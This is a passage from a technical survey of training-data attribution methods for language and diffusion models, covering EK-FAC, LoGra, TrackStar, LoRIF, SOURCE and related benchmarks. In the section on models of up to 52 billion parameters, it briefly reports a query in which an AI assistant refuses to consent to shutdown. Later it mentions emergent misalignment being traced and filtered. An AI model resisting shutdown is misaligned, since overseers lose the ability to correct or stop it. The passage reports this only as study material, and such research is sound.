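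3. **Choose $\lambda$.** Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the projected curvature matrix once, then calculate $\xi$ for a range of $\lambda$ values on a few hundred held-out queries. Start with the value that brings the average closest to 0.5. If retrained models are available, choose by LDS instead.

4. **Compare $k$ with the effective dimension.** The same eigenvalues give an estimate of $d_\lambda$, and $k$ should be at least ten times as large. In the example, that means at least 4,200. The estimate can never exceed $k$, so if it comes close, $k$ is too small to measure it. Raising $\lambda$ would make the comparison look better but could remove useful signal.

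5. **Repeat with another random matrix.** If the top-ranked examples change, increase $k$ or average over more projections. After any change in $k$, choose $\lambda$ again. The same goes for switching to a checkpoint from a different stage of training, since Wang and colleagues found that the LDS also depends strongly on how long the model has trained.

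## Searching the training data of a large language model

Once EK-FAC has fitted its factors, most of the remaining work is computing a separate gradient for every training sequence. This takes roughly as much computation as another training pass. For a large language model, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) write in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that such a pass often costs more than a million dollars. Each new batch of queries requires the whole pass again.

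Full-length gradients take up too much space to store. For a model with eight billion parameters, storing one gradient for each 512-token sequence in a billion tokens of text would take 31 petabytes at two bytes per number. According to Grosse and colleagues, reading gradients back from disk would also be slower than recomputing them. Some researchers therefore recompute the gradients, but reduce the work by using fewer sequences or processing many queries at once. Others compress each gradient, store it once and search the stored gradients for each new query.

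### Filtering by keyword

Grosse and colleagues first tried to discard most of the corpus before computing any gradients. They used TF-IDF, a standard search technique that ranks sequences by the tokens they share with the query and gives rare tokens more weight. In a corpus of a million documents, their formula gives a weight of 0.7 to a token that occurs in half of them and 9.2 to one that occurs in only 100. They kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query and computed influence only for those.

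The filter biases the results. If two queries have different influential sequences, the model may have learned them from different data, or the keywords may have matched different text. The filter also removes sequences related to the query in meaning but not in wording, which are the most interesting for studying how a model generalizes. It does less harm in a search for copied text, since a copy shares most of its tokens with the original.

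### Sharing one pass among many queries

A training gradient doesn't depend on the query, so one pass over the data can serve many queries if their gradients all fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues made them fit by compressing each query gradient after multiplying it by the inverse curvature. For each layer, they replaced the resulting matrix $V$ with a sum of 32 outer products:

$$V\approx\sum_{j=1}^{32}u_jv_j^{\top}$$

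For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, $V$ has 67 million entries. The 32 pairs of vectors have $32\times(4{,}096+16{,}384)=655{,}360$ entries in total, about 100 times fewer. The layer's training gradient is also a sum of outer products, with one term $g_ta_t^{\top}$ for each token $t$, so its dot product with the compressed matrix is the sum of $(u_j^{\top}g_t)(v_j^{\top}a_t)$ over all $j$ and $t$.

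Before it is multiplied by the inverse curvature, the gradient of a 30-token query has a rank of at most 30, because each token contributes one outer product. EK-FAC then divides each entry by its own eigenvalue, which can raise the rank. Rank-32 approximations still gave almost the same scores as the full matrices in a 52-billion-parameter model. Each training gradient could then be used for hundreds of queries.

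Even a shared pass over the whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues had to decide how much of it to search. They fitted a power law to the highest influence scores and used it to estimate how many unfiltered sequences they would need to scan to find ten as influential as the top ten from the keyword filter. For most queries the estimate was about 5 million. They scanned at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens, and acknowledge that they probably missed some more influential than those they found.

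### What the search found in models of up to 52 billion parameters

The search covered four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this a crude measure because it ignores negative scores. They suspect it understates the concentration, since many small positive scores may be noise that negative scores would cancel.

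For eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, influence scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. A score of 0.1 means that adding another copy of a training sequence should make the completion about 10% more likely. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had learned these completions from many sequences together. This conclusion depends on the absolute size of the scores, which curvature approximations estimate much less reliably than their ranking.

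The researchers also found no clear cases of copying in ordinary assistant responses. To check that the method could detect copying, they ran six queries made from famous passages, and the most influential sequences always contained the passage.

Matches became more abstract as models grew. One query was an exchange in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences shared short phrases with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its subject. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with its departing crew. A word problem about selling hair clips matched a legal text about the clips on an elevator cable for the smallest model, and worked mathematics for the largest.

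The researchers also tested influence across languages. They took the ten most influential English sequences for two English queries and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the queries. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

In models of every size, a training sequence's influence depended on its word order. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", influential sequences mentioned the office before the name. When the researchers wrote their own training sequences with the two phrases in the opposite order, the influence fell to nearly zero.

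The published examples are somewhat flattering. The researchers left out sequences whose influence came from just a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, although they could not tell whether such scores were errors. Some of the examples they printed ranked second or third in influence. They also describe the trend towards abstraction across the top 50 sequences for one query, so it does not depend only on these choices. They did not test any of these findings by retraining. They studied pretrained models, while many of the queries came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant.

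### Breaking a score down by layer and token

An EK-FAC score is already a sum over layers. Because a sequence's gradient is a sum over its tokens, the score splits further into one term for each layer and token:

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\nabla_\ell L(q)^{\top}(G_\ell+\lambda_\ell I)^{-1}r_{\ell,t}$$

Here $r_{\ell,t}$ is the part of the training gradient in layer $\ell$ that comes from token $t$.

The lower, middle and upper layers of the 52-billion-parameter model contributed about equally to influence when averaged over the top 500 sequences for each of 50 queries, but individual queries varied. Most of the influence was in the upper layers for simple facts and memorized quotations, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. When Grosse and colleagues recomputed scores using only the middle third of the layers, the top sequences matched the query more by theme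 than by wording. Attribution from the last layer alone would miss these sequences, which fits the large drop in LDS when Park and colleagues restricted TRAK to the last layer.

The token breakdown is harder to interpret. A token's term depends on activations that carry information from earlier tokens and on gradients that carry information from later ones, so it doesn't measure what would happen if that token were missing. The highlight also falls one token before the one being predicted. If a sequence is influential because it teaches the model to predict "George" after "President", the highlight falls on "President". Grosse and colleagues found the breakdown useful for locating the relevant part of a long sequence, but could learn little from whether individual tokens scored positive or negative.

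They also tried to measure the effect of erasing a token. A token appears in training both as a target to predict and as an input for later predictions. Erasing the target is simple because it removes only one term from the loss. They found no satisfactory way to erase the input and settled for replacing the token's embedding (the vector that represents it) with zeros.

Quirke and colleagues tested token scores computed with MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, instead of EK-FAC. They fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters on 130 million tokens and scored each token by its effect on a test of biosecurity knowledge. When they removed the top 10% of tokens and retrained, the loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. Token scores can therefore identify text that matters, but this result doesn't show that EK-FAC's breakdown,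 which takes less compute, does so equally well.

### Storing gradients with a structured projection

The alternative is to store a short version of every training gradient, as TRAK does. But TRAK's software must compute each full gradient before shortening it, and Choe and colleagues found that the software ran out of memory on models with billions of parameters.

Their own method, LoGra, avoids this problem by using the structure on which K-FAC relies. Because the gradient of a linear layer is a sum of outer products, LoGra can shorten the layer's inputs with one random matrix, $P_i$, and its output gradients with another, $P_o$:

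$$P_o\Big(\sum_t g_ta_t^{\top}\Big)P_i^{\top}=\sum_t(P_og_t)(P_ia_t)^{\top}$$

We can compute the right-hand side without forming the full gradient. Suppose we shorten the vectors on both sides of the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs to 64 numbers each. Each sequence then needs $64\times64=4{,}096$ numbers. The two random matrices have 1.3 million entries in total, while a single unstructured matrix with the same output length would have 275 billion.

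Together, the two matrices act as one projection, $P_i\otimes P_o$, which has the same Kronecker form as K-FAC's curvature. LoGra builds each layer's curvature matrix from the shortened gradients, as TRAK does, and inverts it with damping, so it does not have to assume that the curvature itself has Kronecker form. EK-FAC approximates the curvature in every direction of a layer, while LoGra measures it directly but only in a limited set of directions. Hu and colleagues' guarantee for such structured projections still assumes Kronecker curvature.

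LoGra can also choose those directions with K-FAC, replacing the random matrices with the leading eigenvectors of K-FAC's two factors, which keeps the steepest directions. This change improved accuracy on two image datasets but reduced it for GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suspect that their simple version of K-FAC, which ignored the sharing of weights between tokens, gave the wrong directions. They used random projection for their large models.

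"What is Your Data Worth to GPT?" compares LoGra with EK-FAC on Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters, using a billion tokens of web text and one A100 graphics processor.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Data stored | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| Memory used while scoring | 75 GB | 15 GB |
| Query–sequence pairs scored per second | 12.2 | 79,004 |

At these speeds, EK-FAC takes 11,300 hours to score 256 queries. LoGra takes about 60 hours to compute and store the gradients, then less than two hours to score the queries. At the cloud prices the researchers quote, EK-FAC's computation costs about $45,000, while storing LoGra's gradients for a month costs less than $100.

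The 6,500-fold difference in scoring speed overstates LoGra's advantage. EK-FAC processed only four queries at a time in this test and recomputed every training gradient for each group of four. If all 256 queries had shared one pass, as Grosse and colleagues' compression might allow, EK-FAC would have taken about 180 hours at the same rate of gradient computation, three times as long as LoGra takes for its first batch. The difference is much larger for later batches, because LoGra doesn't have to recompute the training gradients.

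In retraining tests on two image datasets and GPT-2, LoGra performed slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than gradient dot products. On the large models, plain influence scores often ranked unusual sequences with very large gradients first, whatever the query. Choe and colleagues reduced this problem by normalizing each score by the sequence's influence on itself.

### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

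TrackStar makes such normalization part of the score. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, designed it to search an entire corpus of 365 million text passages, or 160 billion tokens, for a model with eight billion parameters. Each gradient becomes a short vector $u$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors:

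$$u(z)=R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{v}},\qquad \text{score}=\frac{u(q)^{\top}u(z)}{\|u(q)\|\,\|u(z)\|}$$

The vector $v$ holds the typical squared gradient of each parameter, which the optimizer already estimates during training. Dividing the gradient by $\sqrt{v}$ before projection stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating. $P$ is a two-sided projection like LoGra's, and $R$ is the curvature matrix of the projected gradients. Since $R^{-1/2}$ appears in both vectors, their dot product contains $R^{-1}$, as in an ordinary influence score.

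Using the cosine stops sequences with large gradients from ranking first for every query. If $u(q)=(1,1)$, a training vector $(10,0)$ has a dot product of 10 and a cosine of 0.71, while $(1,1)$ has a dot product of 2 and a cosine of 1. However, the score no longer estimates how much the query's loss would change.

A second adjustment deals with prompts that share a template. When the curvature matrix was built only from training data, the top results tended to match the template's wording instead of containing the fact. Chang and colleagues therefore make $R$ a weighted average of a matrix from the training gradients and one from the query gradients, with 90% or 99% of the weight on the query matrix. Directions common to all the queries then have high curvature, so they count for less.

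TrackStar stores 65,536 numbers per passage. At two bytes each, the whole corpus takes up about 48 terabytes.

To test influence without retraining, Chang and colleagues used a "tail-patch" score. They trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten retrieved passages separately, and averaged the resulting increases in the probability of the correct answer. TrackStar's passages raised the probability more than those found by the keyword search BM25, although BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. As models grew and trained on more data, the passages that influenced them were more likely to state the fact, which fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that larger models are influenced by more relevant text. A tail patch measures the effect of extra training on a passage at the end, which can differ from the effect of leaving the passage out from the start.

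In the same experiments, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank for finding passages that state a fact fell from 0.401 with 300 distracting candidates per query to 0.001 at full scale, among 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute most of this failure to TRAK's output function, as applied to whole sequences, and to its lack of length normalization.

Quirke and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. TrackStar had an LDS of 0.18, compared with 0.26 for EK-FAC. They attributed the difference to compression. The cosine may also contribute, because it discards the sizes of the effects that the LDS adds up.

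### Compressing gradients faster

LoGra still multiplies every input and output gradient by a dense matrix. *GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by exploiting the many zeros in single-example gradients. A ReLU activation outputs zero for every negative input, so the corresponding weights receive no gradient.

GraSS's sparse projection multiplies each gradient entry by a random sign and adds it to one randomly chosen position in a shorter vector. For example, the gradient $(3,0,0,-2,0,1)$ can be projected to a vector of length two. If the 3 goes to the first position with a plus sign, the −2 to the second with a minus sign, and the 1 to the first with a minus sign, the result is $(3-1,\,2)=(2,2)$. This takes three operations, one for each nonzero entry, regardless of the shorter vector's length, whereas a dense projection takes more operations as that vector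 gets longer.

GraSS discards most of the parameters before projecting. It can choose which parameters to keep at random or learn a selection that best preserves the gradient dot products. The total work depends on the number of parameters kept instead of the size of the model. FactGraSS, a variant for linear layers, also avoids forming the full gradient.

On Llama-3.1-8B, FactGraSS compressed gradients up to 165% faster than LoGra. This speedup applies only to the compression step. The two methods need the same storage if they keep the same number of values per sequence. The researchers report that FactGraSS's accuracy stayed competitive in standard tests. Models with smooth activation functions, such as Llama, produce fewer exact zeros than ReLU networks, so more of their speedup probably comes from discarding parameters.

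### Keeping more directions in less space

Storing more numbers per gradient makes LoGra more accurate but slows searches. In one GPT-2 test, reading the stored gradients took 96% of the 211 seconds needed to score 1,000 queries. The curvature matrix grows even faster than the stored gradients. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, reducing both dimensions by a factor of four leaves $192\times768=147{,}456$ numbers per gradient, and the curvature matrix takes up 87 gigabytes.

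LoRIF (Low-Rank Influence Functions) approximates each stored, projected training gradient matrix by one or more outer products, as Grosse and colleagues did for query gradients. For this layer, a single outer product needs $192+768=960$ numbers, about 154 times fewer than the full matrix.

LoRIF also keeps only the $r$ directions with the highest curvature and treats the rest as flat, so only damping limits their contribution. With $r=4{,}096$, the example layer needs 2.4 gigabytes instead of 87.

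The comparison in *LoRIF* used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, 232,585 training sequences and 487 queries. Its LDS follows Park and colleagues' protocol. Storage is in gibibytes (1 GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes).

| Method | LDS | Storage (GiB) | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, most accurate | 0.343 | 511 | 287 seconds |
| LoGra, large | 0.312 | 575 | 211 seconds |
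| TrackStar, large | 0.262 | 575 | 241 seconds |
| LoGra, medium | 0.214 | 144 | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 17 | 26 seconds |
| LoRIF, small | 0.139 | 4.1 | 3 seconds |
| LoGra, small | 0.137 | 36 | 16 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 575 | 210 seconds |

EK-FAC was the most accurate but by far the slowest. Its 20 hours could probably be reduced, since LoGra computed and stored the gradients of the same sequences in less than 25 minutes. The most accurate version of LoRIF was also slow to prepare, taking six hours, compared with seven hours for EK-FAC and 37 minutes for the large version of LoGra.

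Most of LoRIF's loss of accuracy came from the outer products. When the researchers stored the projected gradients in full but kept the simplified curvature, the LDS rose to 0.388, which is within the margin of error of EK-FAC's. The stored gradients took up 2,298 GiB, or about ten megabytes for each 512-token sequence. Random projection can therefore match EK-FAC on this model, but only with a very large amount of storage.

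The researchers also tested LoRIF on the fine-tuning data of two larger models, using a version of the tail-patch score measured after one training step on all the top sequences together. On OLMo-3-7B, with 2.2 million training examples, LoRIF scored 0.99% with 647 GiB of stored gradients, while LoGra scored 0.55% with 1,639 GiB. On Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million examples, LoRIF scored 0.39% and LoGra 0.18%, and LoRIF again used less storage. Preparation on the larger model took 180 to 200 hours, almost all of it spent computing gradients, because storing compressed gradients avoids later passes over the data but still requires the first.

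### Tracing a fine-tuned model to its pretraining data

Most deployed language models are fine-tuned, although much of the information in them comes from pretraining. If fine-tuning leaves the output layer in place, we can evaluate the pretraining loss at the fine-tuned weights and use the ordinary influence formula. This fails if, for example, fine-tuning replaces the token-prediction layer with a two-class classifier, because the pretraining loss is not defined for the new model.

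Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, link the two stages by assuming that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained weights $\theta^{\text{pt}}$:

$$\theta^{\text{ft}}=\arg\min_\theta\;L_{\text{ft}}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta-\theta^{\text{pt}}\|^2$$

Removing a pretraining example shifts the pretrained weights, which in turn shifts the point towards which the penalty pulls the fine-tuned weights. Applying the derivation of the influence function to each stage gives, up to a constant factor,

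$$\nabla L(q,\theta^{\text{ft}})^{\top}\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{pt}}(z,\theta^{\text{pt}}).$$

The query gradient comes from the fine-tuned model and the training gradient from the pretrained one, so the two models can have different output layers.

Suppose pretraining fits a single number to 1, 2, 3 and 6, which gives 3. Fine-tuning then fits it to 5 with $\alpha=1$, which gives 4, halfway between 3 and 5. The influence function estimates that removing the 6 from pretraining lowers the pretrained value by 0.75. The fine-tuned value then falls by half as much, 0.375. A smaller $\alpha$ would make the fine-tuned value depend less on the pretrained value.

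Real fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. Bao and colleagues add it afterwards to describe a process that stays near its starting point for other reasons, such as a low learning rate and few steps. The user therefore has to choose $\alpha$.

They approximate both curvature matrices with EK-FAC, which must be fitted once for each model. To avoid computing gradients for the whole pretraining corpus, they consider only passages similar in meaning to the query. This is less crude than matching keywords, but it can still exclude influential text that doesn't resemble the query. On their fact-tracing benchmark, the two-stage score outperformed the ordinary one. They also applied it to dolly-v2-3b, a public model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and found that MLP weights contributed proportionally more to the scores than attention weights.

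### Software in 2026

Choe and colleagues released LogIX, which adds LoGra to existing PyTorch training code. The code for GraSS and LoRIF is also public. Kronfluence can still be used for EK-FAC, and dattri can be used to compare many methods on models up to the size of GPT-2.

Bergson, from the research group EleutherAI, supports both workflows. It can store projected gradients on disk and search them exactly, or approximately with FAISS, a library for fast similarity search. It can also read through the training data and keep only the scores for a fixed set of queries. This avoids lossy compression and a large store of gradients, but new queries require another pass through the data. Users can choose among K-FAC, EK-FAC and TrackStar's curvature matrix, score whole sequences or single tokens, and divide the work among several machines. Sindlinger and colleagues used Bergson for their controlled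 tests, scoring samples of about five million sentences.

Bergson also has the first open-source versions of TrackStar, MAGIC and SOURCE. LoRA fine-tuning trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so for models tuned this way Bergson can use the gradients of those matrices alone, which are far shorter. Its built-in checks include the LDS and, for models too large to retrain many times, a test of whether attribution retrieves training text that implies a given fact.

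Some behaviours have no single correct completion from which to compute a query gradient. A Bergson user can instead generate several responses, have another language model rate how strongly each shows the behaviour, and trace a loss weighted by those ratings back to the training data. Quirke and colleagues cite an application to emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general. Filtering out the training data that this method identified reduced the misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text.

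## How the two methods compare when models are retrained

A fair comparison of EK-FAC and TRAK uses the same queries and retrained networks for both. TRAK's benchmark does not provide one, because its influence baseline used only the last layer's gradients. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests both methods on small regression networks, image classifiers and the language model BERT. It also introduces SOURCE, which uses EK-FAC's curvature estimate but follows an example's effect through training.

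Each task used 100 random subsets of the training data, with between 5 and 100 networks trained on each. The table gives the LDS for a three-layer network trained on about a tenth of FashionMNIST, where each subset contained half of that data.

| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, cheaper version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
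| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

EK-FAC was more accurate with one model than TRAK was with ten. It also beat a direct estimate that compared the average outputs of networks trained with and without each example. That estimate had an LDS of only 0.11, even though it used 512 networks.

The settings probably put TRAK at a disadvantage. Its projection dimension was 4,096, close to the number of training images (about 6,000), and it used no damping. A smaller projection or some damping might have raised TRAK's LDS considerably. EK-FAC also used almost no damping ($10^{-8}$), so neither method performed as well as it could have.

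The other results appear only in plots. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every standard task with one model, and on every task except CIFAR-10 with ten. GPT-2 has no TRAK result because no public implementation for language modelling was available. The ranking of the methods changed little with subset size. All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

### Separating noise from shared errors

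Averaging over models removes errors that differ from one model to the next, but not errors that all the models share. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe the effect with the formula

$$\rho_E=\frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1+c/E}}.$$

Here $\rho_E$ is the correlation with retraining when scores are averaged over $E$ models, $\rho_\infty$ is its limit as $E$ grows, and $c$ is the ratio of noise to signal in one model's scores. Forecasts from two models were usually within 0.008 of the LDS measured for larger ensembles.

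Applying the formula to the FashionMNIST results gives a noise ratio of about 1.6 for EK-FAC and 0.4 for SOURCE. As the number of models grows, their correlations approach limits of about 0.48 and 0.54. These are rough estimates, because the formula describes the Pearson correlation and the table contains rounded rank correlations. SOURCE's lead over EK-FAC shrinks from 0.16 with one model to 0.08 with ten and perhaps 0.06 with very many. Most of its single-model advantage seems to come from less noisy scores, perhaps because it averages gradients and curvature over six checkpoints. TracIn gains almost nothing from averaging over models, so nearly all of its error must be shared between them.

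TRAK's LDS rose by a factor of 3.25 with ten models. If a single model's scores were almost pure noise, averaging the scores of ten models would multiply the correlation by at most $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16. Rounding could explain the difference. TRAK's ensemble also uses models trained on half the data and multiplies two averages, so the formula cannot give TRAK's limit, but ten models were probably far from enough to reach it. Vary and colleagues also found single-model TRAK scores unusually noisy. On CIFAR-10 they needed five models for a reliable forecast, instead of two.

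### Noise in the retrained models

The retrained outputs contain noise as well. Vary and colleagues measured it by training 12,000 networks for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 each for QNLI and WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. They trained 40 networks on each CIFAR-10 subset and 20 on each subset for the other two datasets. The table shows the median ratio of seed variance to the variance caused by the choice of subset. The last two columns, calculated from this ratio, show the highest Pearson correlation a perfect method could reach.

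| Task | Noise ratio | Ceiling, 5 seeds | Ceiling, 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Noise lowers every method's correlation on a task by about the same factor, so it shouldn't change which method ranks first. But it distorts comparisons between papers. Park and colleagues used five seeds for each CIFAR-10 subset and Bae and colleagues used 20, so the same attribution scores would get an LDS about 20% higher in Bae and colleagues' test.

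Two seeds per subset are enough to correct for this. Suppose the two-seed averages have a variance of 2 across subsets, and outputs for the same subset have a variance of 1.5 between seeds. Noise then contributes $1.5/2=0.75$ to the first variance, leaving 1.25 for the effect of the data. A measured correlation of 0.40 is corrected to $0.40\times\sqrt{2/1.25}\approx0.51$. With such a correction, Vary and colleagues could estimate the usual five-seed LDS just as accurately with a half to a fifth as many retrained networks. They published the outputs of their retrained networks, so other researchers can test attribution methods on these tasks without retraining.

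Both EK-FAC and TRAK were run on all three tasks, but most of the scores are reported only in plots. EK-FAC with ten models had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.464 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. EK-FAC failed on Gemma-2B in the MAGIC experiments, perhaps partly because the target there was a single run with a fixed seed instead of an average over seeds.

### Why SOURCE does better on unfinished and multi-stage training

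SOURCE divides a training run into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Consider a direction with curvature $h$, and a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. Removing an example during this segment changes the weights along that direction by $1/n$ times the example's gradient, multiplied by

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta Kh}}{h}.$$

Every later segment multiplies this change by its own factor $e^{-\eta Kh}$, because further training moves the weights towards the minimum of the later loss. The undamped influence function uses $1/h$ instead, as if training had reached the minimum in every direction. The table below compares the two for stages with $\eta K=10$.

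| Curvature $h$ | Undamped influence function | SOURCE, one stage | SOURCE, after a second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 8.6 |

The influence function overestimates the effect about tenfold in the flattest direction, because training has barely begun to move the weights in that direction. A second stage of training erases almost all of the first stage's effect in the steepest direction but leaves most of it in the flattest. An influence function computed from the final model cannot represent this difference between stages.

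To test unfinished training, Bae and colleagues trained models on versions of the concrete and FashionMNIST data in which 30% of the targets were wrong, stopping after three epochs to avoid overfitting. EK-FAC did worse than TracIn on both, reversing their usual order, and SOURCE did best. To test multi-stage training, they trained on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. They asked how the first set affected the final model's outputs on digits from the second. EK-FAC and TRAK had to treat the two sets as one, while SOURCE could keep the stages separate. SOURCE did well here and in a similar test, which used photographs, cartoons and sketches, then paintings. In these four tests, SOURCE with one model usually beat the other methods with ten.

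Better damping might remove part of this advantage. For the standard FashionMNIST run, allowing for momentum, SOURCE's damping rule $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$ gives about 0.0018, which is 180,000 times the damping EK-FAC received. For the three-epoch run it gives about 0.035. Bae and colleagues also found that SOURCE, even with a single segment, beat influence functions on linear and logistic regressions trained for three epochs. Its lead shrank with further training, as one would expect if the main problem was too little damping in directions where training had not yet converged. Damping would not fix the two-stage case, where the effect of early data has to shrink in steep directions.

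A separate test counted how many of 100 correctly classified test images or sentences the models got wrong after being retrained without the examples each method ranked as most helpful. Removing SOURCE's top-ranked examples caused the most errors, including on CIFAR-10, where its ten-model LDS was not the highest.

SOURCE fits curvature and computes training gradients at every checkpoint, so with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC. A variant first averages the weights within each of the three segments, which reduces this to about three times as much. Users also need the intermediate checkpoints and the learning-rate schedule, which developers of published models often don't release.

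### When only the finished model is available

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, argues that when the training process is unknown, the target should instead be how sensitive the finished model is to an example. The paper measures this by training the model further, with and without the example, subtracting the effect of further training itself, and averaging over random runs. In the earlier example of a model that stops at 2.5 before reaching the mean, this adjustment gives the correct effect of −1 instead of −0.5.

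This changes which method counts as accurate. Under SOURCE's assumptions, the effect of leaving an example out of further training has the same factor, $(1-e^{-\eta Kh})/h$. When further training is very short, the factor is about $\eta K$ in every direction, so the gradient dot product is the right score. The factor approaches $1/h$ as training gets longer, and the influence function becomes the right score instead. The experiments, on tabular, image and text data, partly agree with this. Dot-product methods were sometimes very accurate early in further training but became less accurate as it continued. Influence functions were more stable, though surprisingly inaccurate.

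A dot-product method could therefore do better than other methods on this test and worse on LDS. Further training shows what the finished model would still learn or forget, while retraining from scratch shows how the data shaped it. An example that mattered early in training may have little effect on further training if the model has also learned its content from other examples.

### Image generators

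A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to an image, then generates new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Its training loss is the squared difference between the added noise and the predicted noise. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced a variant of TRAK called D-TRAK, found better quantities to attribute than this loss, the obvious choice. The best was the squared size of the predicted noise, which doesn't involve the added noise. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), which introduced another projection-based method, also notes that replacing the training loss improved D-TRAK's results.

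In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) instead kept the real loss and changed the curvature matrix. Earlier diffusion methods, including D-TRAK, used the empirical Fisher, which is built from gradients of the training loss. Halving every error the model makes divides this matrix by four. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used the Gauss-Newton matrix of the network's output, which does not depend on the errors. They estimated it by adding random noise to each prediction and treating the result as the target, then approximated it with K-FAC and corrected the eigenvalues as in EK-FAC.

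Their method beat earlier ones on LDS and when they retrained the model without the top-ranked images, and it did not need tuning for each method and task. The eigenvalue correction noticeably improved the results. Storing query gradients at lower numerical precision worked much better than the low-rank compression Grosse and colleagues used for language models, probably because gradients in diffusion models do not have low rank.

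Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, tested K-FAC with a different target. Their method, TID, estimates how much removing a training image would change the model's denoising output around a generated image, then squares the result, so it doesn't distinguish helpful from harmful examples. They compared TID with D-TRAK, DAS (from *Diffusion Attribution Score*) and MUCS, which briefly trains the model to forget each generated image.

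For each method, the top 2% of training images for every query were combined into one set and removed, and the model was retrained from scratch. The query images were then generated again from the same starting noise. After random removal, the new images look almost the same as the old ones, so larger changes suggest that a method found training images that mattered. The score is 0.5 if the changes are no larger than after random removal and 1 if they are always larger. The figures are averages over four measures of image similarity and six runs.

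| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MS-COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID, with K-FAC | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| Image similarity (DINO) | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |

TID beat both projection-based methods, D-TRAK and DAS, on all three datasets. On MS-COCO, D-TRAK did slightly worse than DINO, which compares images without using the diffusion model. But D-TRAK and DAS were designed for another type of diffusion model, and Liu and colleagues had to adapt them, which may have put the two methods at a disadvantage.

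The curvature approximation explains only part of TID's lead. The researchers changed one component at a time on CIFAR-10:

| Change to TID | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.835 |
| Attribute the squared size of the output, as D-TRAK does | 0.814 |
| Attribute the training loss | 0.757 |
| Use different random noise for the query and training images | 0.758 |
| Keep the size of each gradient | 0.783 |
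| Use Gauss-Newton curvature with sampled targets | 0.792 |

Attributing the training loss lowered accuracy the most, which supports D-TRAK's original finding. But even when both methods used D-TRAK's target, the K-FAC version scored 0.814 and D-TRAK scored 0.671. Differences in noise sampling and gradient normalization probably explain much of the remaining gap. No test replaced K-FAC with random projection while keeping everything else the same, so the experiment does not show how much projection itself reduces accuracy.

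The last row conflicts with the advice of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who preferred Gauss-Newton curvature with sampled targets to the empirical Fisher. Liu and colleagues found the opposite, but their matrix comes from gradients of the summed output rather than the loss, so it lacks the dependence on errors that made the empirical Fisher unattractive. They also normalized gradients and judged the methods by changes in images rather than by LDS. Each result could be right for its own method.

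### Does a language model's influential text contain what the model learned?

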